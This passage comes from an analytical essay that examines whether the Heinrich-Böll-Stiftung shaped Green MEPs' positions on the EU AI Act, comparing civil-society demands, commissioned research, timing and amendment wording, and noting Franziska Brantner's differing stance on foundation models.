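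The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's Hong Kong office has a profile of Lagodinsky that describes him as "AI Act Co-Rep for the Greens/EFA group". It uses the present tense for his work on the negotiations, so the office probably wrote it while the bill was still under negotiation. Such profiles usually accompany a contribution. The foundation's profile *Alexandre Erler* lists two articles with their dates, but Lagodinsky's lists none. He was not among the speakers at the 2022 webinars, and his name does not appear in the foundation's list of digital articles from its East Asian offices for 2020 to 2023. He may have spoken at some other event, but what he contributed is unconfirmed. The profile shows that his former employer knew about his role in the negotiations, but not that it advised him.

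The foundation tried more directly to influence another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. In June 2021 its Brussels office published a paper on how platforms moderate content from LGBTIQA+ people, with policy recommendations for the forthcoming negotiations on the Act. The other reports that the office features in the foundation's *Technology and Digitalisation* collection deal with subjects such as disinformation and the right to repair, and none is about the AI Act. This selection suggests that platforms were the office's priority, though it may have given advice on AI in private.

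On 6 February 2026 the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung published an analysis of AI deregulation in the United States and the EU by Sophie al Mutawaly, who argued that large technology companies stood to gain while the public bore the risks. It appeared four days after Lagodinsky presented his draft opinion on the Digital Omnibus, too late to influence the draft but in time for the negotiations that followed. That June the foundation's Brussels office published an interview, *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying* (2026), and added a link to a policy paper by the Greens, in this case passing the Greens' ideas on to its own readers.

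## Other sources of Green positions, and the evidence that separates the explanations

Similar demands from the foundation and the Greens do not prove that the Greens learned from the foundation. Both could have taken ideas from the same campaigners. The ideas could also have started with Green legislators, whom the foundation then invited to explain them to its readers. Some evidence supports each alternative.

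### The campaigners' demands

On 30 November 2021, EDRi and nine other organisations, including Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and the European Disability Forum, published *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021), with nine goals for amending the Commission's proposal. According to AlgorithmWatch, 123 organisations eventually signed it. EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021) does not list the foundation among the signatories.

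The coalition wanted to ban remote biometric identification in public places, without exceptions, for companies as well as the police. It also wanted to ban emotion recognition and the use of AI to predict crimes, and to require organisations to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights and the environment before using it. It argued that checks on the product alone would miss some of the harm, because developers cannot foresee everything their customers will do with a system.

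The coalition also objected to sorting AI systems into fixed risk categories in advance, because the risk depends partly on the context. It concluded that the EU should be able to add new bans as the technology changed. Joffres started from the same premise in his report for the foundation's Hong Kong project, but concluded that lawmakers should be careful about bans.

Green members tabled their amendments the following spring. Parltrack, a website that archives the Parliament's records, has lists for individual members. Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)* contains 601 amendments to the AI Act from March to June 2022, and Parltrack's *297 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2021/0106(COD)* covers Geese. Several of them match the coalition's goals:

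| Subject | Coalition, November 2021 | Green amendments, March to June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | Ban it without exceptions, for live and recorded footage | Delete the conditions for live use by police; drop the distinction between live and recorded footage |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | Cover every kind of vulnerability, not only age and disability | Refer to the vulnerabilities of individuals in general |
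| New dangers | Create a way to add banned practices | Keep the list of banned practices under constant review |
| Explanations | Give people a right to an explanation of decisions made with AI | Guarantee a right to an explanation across all AI systems |
| Disability | Require all AI systems to be accessible, consistent with the European Accessibility Act | Have providers follow the European Accessibility Act |
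| Environment | Publish the resource use and emissions of all AI systems | Design systems, especially high-risk ones, to measure, record and reduce their resource use |

The match on disability is the best evidence that the Greens listened to the coalition. They would probably have cared about surveillance and energy use anyway, but it is a more specific match that both referred to the same accessibility law. The European Disability Forum had helped draft the coalition's goals.

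But the Greens departed from the list in places. The coalition wanted to ban manipulative systems without requiring proof of harm, whereas the Green amendment still referred to likely harm. The Greens went further on the environment in one respect, since the coalition had asked only for transparency, as a first step. Lagodinsky also proposed banning software that monitors students for cheating in exams, which was not among the coalition's goals.

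After the rapporteurs published their draft report in April 2022, the coalition checked it against the nine goals and asked members of the Parliament to support amendments to protect people affected by AI, according to AlgorithmWatch. The Greens tabled their amendments in the lead committees on 13 June. When trilogue negotiations began the next summer, 150 organisations made a similar appeal to all three institutions, according to EDRi's *Civil society calls on EU to protect people’s rights* (2023).

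The foundation had meanwhile interviewed EDRi's Sarah Chander and invited her to speak at a webinar. So the same campaigners were supplying arguments to both the foundation and the Greens, which would explain much of the similarity between their positions.

### Research the Greens commissioned

Greens/EFA also paid for its own research. In *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU member states*, Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues (2021) examined how European authorities were using facial recognition and related technologies. Most of the projects they found were local experiments, but they thought growing biometric databases and repeated trials with live cameras had made mass surveillance more than a remote possibility.

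Their case studies gave the Greens concrete examples. In 2017, Brussels Airport acquired four facial recognition cameras for the airport police without the knowledge of the body that supervises police data. That body later ruled that this use did not meet the legal conditions. A French court stopped facial recognition at two high schools, in Nice and Marseille, because students could not freely consent to something their school asked of them. A project in Rotterdam used sensors in street lamps to look for burglars, but ended without enough data for a computer to recognise suspicious movements.

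The group presented the study on 25 October 2021. According to a Greens/EFA press release (2021), Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, had commissioned it, and Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party coordinated the group's campaign for a ban. Breyer called the report "further proof" of the danger, and the group had criticised facial recognition in public places six months earlier. The study therefore probably gave the Greens evidence for a position they already held.

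Ragazzi and colleagues also described four positions in the debate, from active promotion to an outright ban, and noted that several European and national NGOs had called for a ban. This fits the view that the demand came from campaigners. Their study also shows that the group did not depend on the foundation for detailed research, at least on the subject that mattered most to the group.

### Green legislators as a source of ideas

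The foundation's interviews with Alexandra Geese show ideas moving from a legislator to the foundation. In September 2021, Geese was already "just as heavily engaged" with AI as with the Digital Services Act, according to *The Parliamentary View* (2021), an interview by eco, the German internet industry association. In the Green European Journal's *Can Europe Shape Its Digital Space*, she and the technology expert Marietje Schaake discussed how Europe could develop its own approach to digital technology, with investment and digital rights.

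Geese returned to this theme in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP* (2025). She criticised attempts to weaken the AI Act but said European companies must be able to apply it easily. She also supported a public network of supercomputers and favoured small language models for fields such as health care over imitating the United States or China. Fourteen months later, in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digital sovereignty is not achieved by copying existing data-hungry and polarising platform* (2026), she again argued for specialised AI and promoted EuroStack, an initiative she co-founded to develop European alternatives for everything from chips to software.

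In the interview *A Shield Without a Sword* (Stollmeyer, 2026), Geese told the Green European Journal that the Commission's plans for data law would let data brokers sell sensitive information for AI training, as long as the brokers themselves could not trace it to individuals. The foundation republished the interview but did not commission it, so it was passing on a Green legislator's views.

Influence may have run in both directions. In the 2025 interview, the foundation asked whether the AI race was sacrificing Europe's sustainability goals, and Geese proposed efficient data centres, renewable power and lower water use. Such a question can draw a politician's attention to a problem, but Geese had already raised energy use in her answer to the first question.

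The foundation's Brussels event of 22 April 2026 is harder to interpret. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Empire of AI meets European democracy* (2026) announced a conversation between Geese and Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI. They were to discuss how the EU could build on its laws on digital platforms and markets to promote AI that respects democratic values and protects workers. Geese could have learned something new about the industry from Hao and presented her own views on regulation to the foundation's audience.

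Like the event, the foundation's published interviews date from after the EU adopted the AI Act. They are good evidence of the relationship in 2025 and 2026, but they do not show that legislators were the source of what the foundation published during the negotiations. Geese's appearance at the 2022 webinar, where she spoke as a legislator, dates from that earlier period. Many of the foundation's other contributors were academics and campaigners with no evident need to get their ideas from the Greens.

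### Timing and wording

Timing provides the strongest evidence against the foundation's influence on the issue of facial recognition, which Greens/EFA had criticised before Chander's interview appeared. On 6 October 2021 the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution on police use of AI that called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. In *Ambitionierter Aufschlag für die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Fanta, Köver and Dinges interviewed Chander and her colleague Ella Jakubowska about the vote, which Jakubowska linked to a campaign by 65 organisations, with 62,000 supporters. The Parliament as a whole had thus backed a ban before the foundation published Erler's article on prohibitions in January 2022.

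The dates are less clear evidence on predictive policing. The foundation published its interview with Chander five months before the resolution, which also opposed police use of AI to predict people's behaviour, so the interview could have influenced the Greens. But Chander was publicly making the same case for EDRi, and she called the vote a "litmus test" of the Parliament's views on AI and rights.

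The amendments weaken the strongest timing-based evidence for the foundation's influence, which concerned AI's environmental costs. Lagodinsky proposed in JURI on 24 March 2022 that risk assessments should consider AI's environmental impact in every sector, a month before the foundation published its commentary on AI's effects on workers and the environment. The commentary could still have influenced the more detailed amendment of 13 June, which called for systems that measure and reduce their own use of resources. However, the coalition had demanded transparency about resource use in November 2021, before both the commentary and Djeffal's remark that the debate rarely mentioned AI's energy costs.

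Wording could provide stronger evidence than dates, because people who agree rarely write identical sentences by chance. The European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) contains an example from December 2021, when members of the special committee on AI were amending a report by the Christian Democrat Axel Voss. Damian Boeselager, acting for Greens/EFA, proposed a paragraph on regulatory sandboxes, which let developers test AI under supervision without applying all the usual rules. Voss and several colleagues proposed almost the same paragraph, and both versions praised "the unique chance to experiment in a fast, agile and controlled manner".

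Either one side copied the other or both worked from a common draft, but the example does not show who wrote the text first. It does show that Green amendments sometimes shared text with outside documents, even those of political opponents, and that such borrowing is easy to recognise when both versions are public.

No comparable match between a Green amendment and a foundation publication is known. This is only modest evidence against influence, since no published study compares all of Lagodinsky's amendments with the foundation's work. The lack of citations to the foundation is even weaker evidence, because legislators could use its ideas without naming it. The footnotes in his and Geese's amendments to the opening recitals refer to EU documents, as one would expect in a legal text.

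### Contacts and careers

Records of meetings could reveal contacts that the texts do not show. Since 2019 the Parliament has required shadow rapporteurs to publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists about the bills they negotiate. The EU's Transparency Register, a public database of organisations that try to influence EU policy, exempts political parties but not organisations affiliated with them, so the foundation's party affiliation does not exempt it. It is unconfirmed whether Lagodinsky or van Sparrentak declared any meeting with the foundation about the AI Act.

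A declared meeting would show an opportunity for influence, but not what anyone said or whether it changed an amendment. An empty record would not rule out contact, because members do not have to declare spontaneous or purely social conversations. The foundation held a networking reception after the event with Hao and Geese, for example, and Lagodinsky could also have discussed the bill socially with former colleagues. His career made this kind of informal contact easiest, and public records are least likely to capture it.

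The politicians' careers are a better test, at least on biometric surveillance. If Lagodinsky had brought the group's position from the foundation, he would probably have led its early campaign, but the group's 2021 press release named Breyer as the coordinator and Bricmont as the person who had commissioned the study. Neither is known to have worked for the foundation, and Breyer was not a member of the Green party. The group evidently did not need Lagodinsky's background to develop and promote its demand for a ban.

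Geese and van Sparrentak also supported the Green line on the AI Act, and neither is known to have worked for the foundation. Their agreement with Lagodinsky is weaker evidence, because the three worked together. The first seven amendments that Parltrack lists for Geese in the lead committees have the same numbers and text as Lagodinsky's, so the two signed them jointly. Either of them may have drafted the amendments, with the other agreeing to them. Breyer and Bricmont's campaign is more informative because it began before the group tabled these amendments.

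### The case of Franziska Brantner

Franziska Brantner also had ties to the foundation, but she defended a different position on general-purpose AI models. As a Green member of the European Parliament, she declared a seat on the foundation's supervisory board, for which it reimbursed her expenses, according to Powerbase's *Franziska Katharina Brantner*. She also reportedly worked in its Tel Aviv and Washington offices before university. By 2023 she was a parliamentary state secretary (a junior minister) in Germany's economy ministry, which shared responsibility for the AI Act with the digital ministry, led by the liberal Volker Wissing.

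That November, Germany, France and Italy proposed a code of conduct that would be voluntary but binding on companies that signed up, with no penalties at first, according to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023). The three governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI rather than from the technology itself, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Brantner defended the proposal as a balance between using AI's opportunities and limiting its risks. Greens/EFA wanted binding rules for the models themselves.

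Brantner had already said in a debate on 13 October 2023 that the risk-based approach would make a great deal of AI possible, according to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), so she had not suddenly changed her mind. In the same debate Tabea Rößner, also a Green, called demands for deregulation "anachronistic" and argued that common standards gave companies legal certainty. The two statements are compatible, since a person can support strict rules for risky uses of AI without wanting separate rules for the underlying models.

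The simplest explanation for the disagreement between Brantner and Lagodinsky is that they held different offices. She represented a coalition government that included Wissing's party, which strongly opposed regulating the technology itself, while he negotiated for a parliamentary group that had already voted for binding rules. Her public defence of the German proposal may not show what she would have preferred if the Greens had governed alone. But if working for the foundation or sitting on its board gave people a common position on AI, it did not stop two prominent Greens from disagreeing over the rules for these models.
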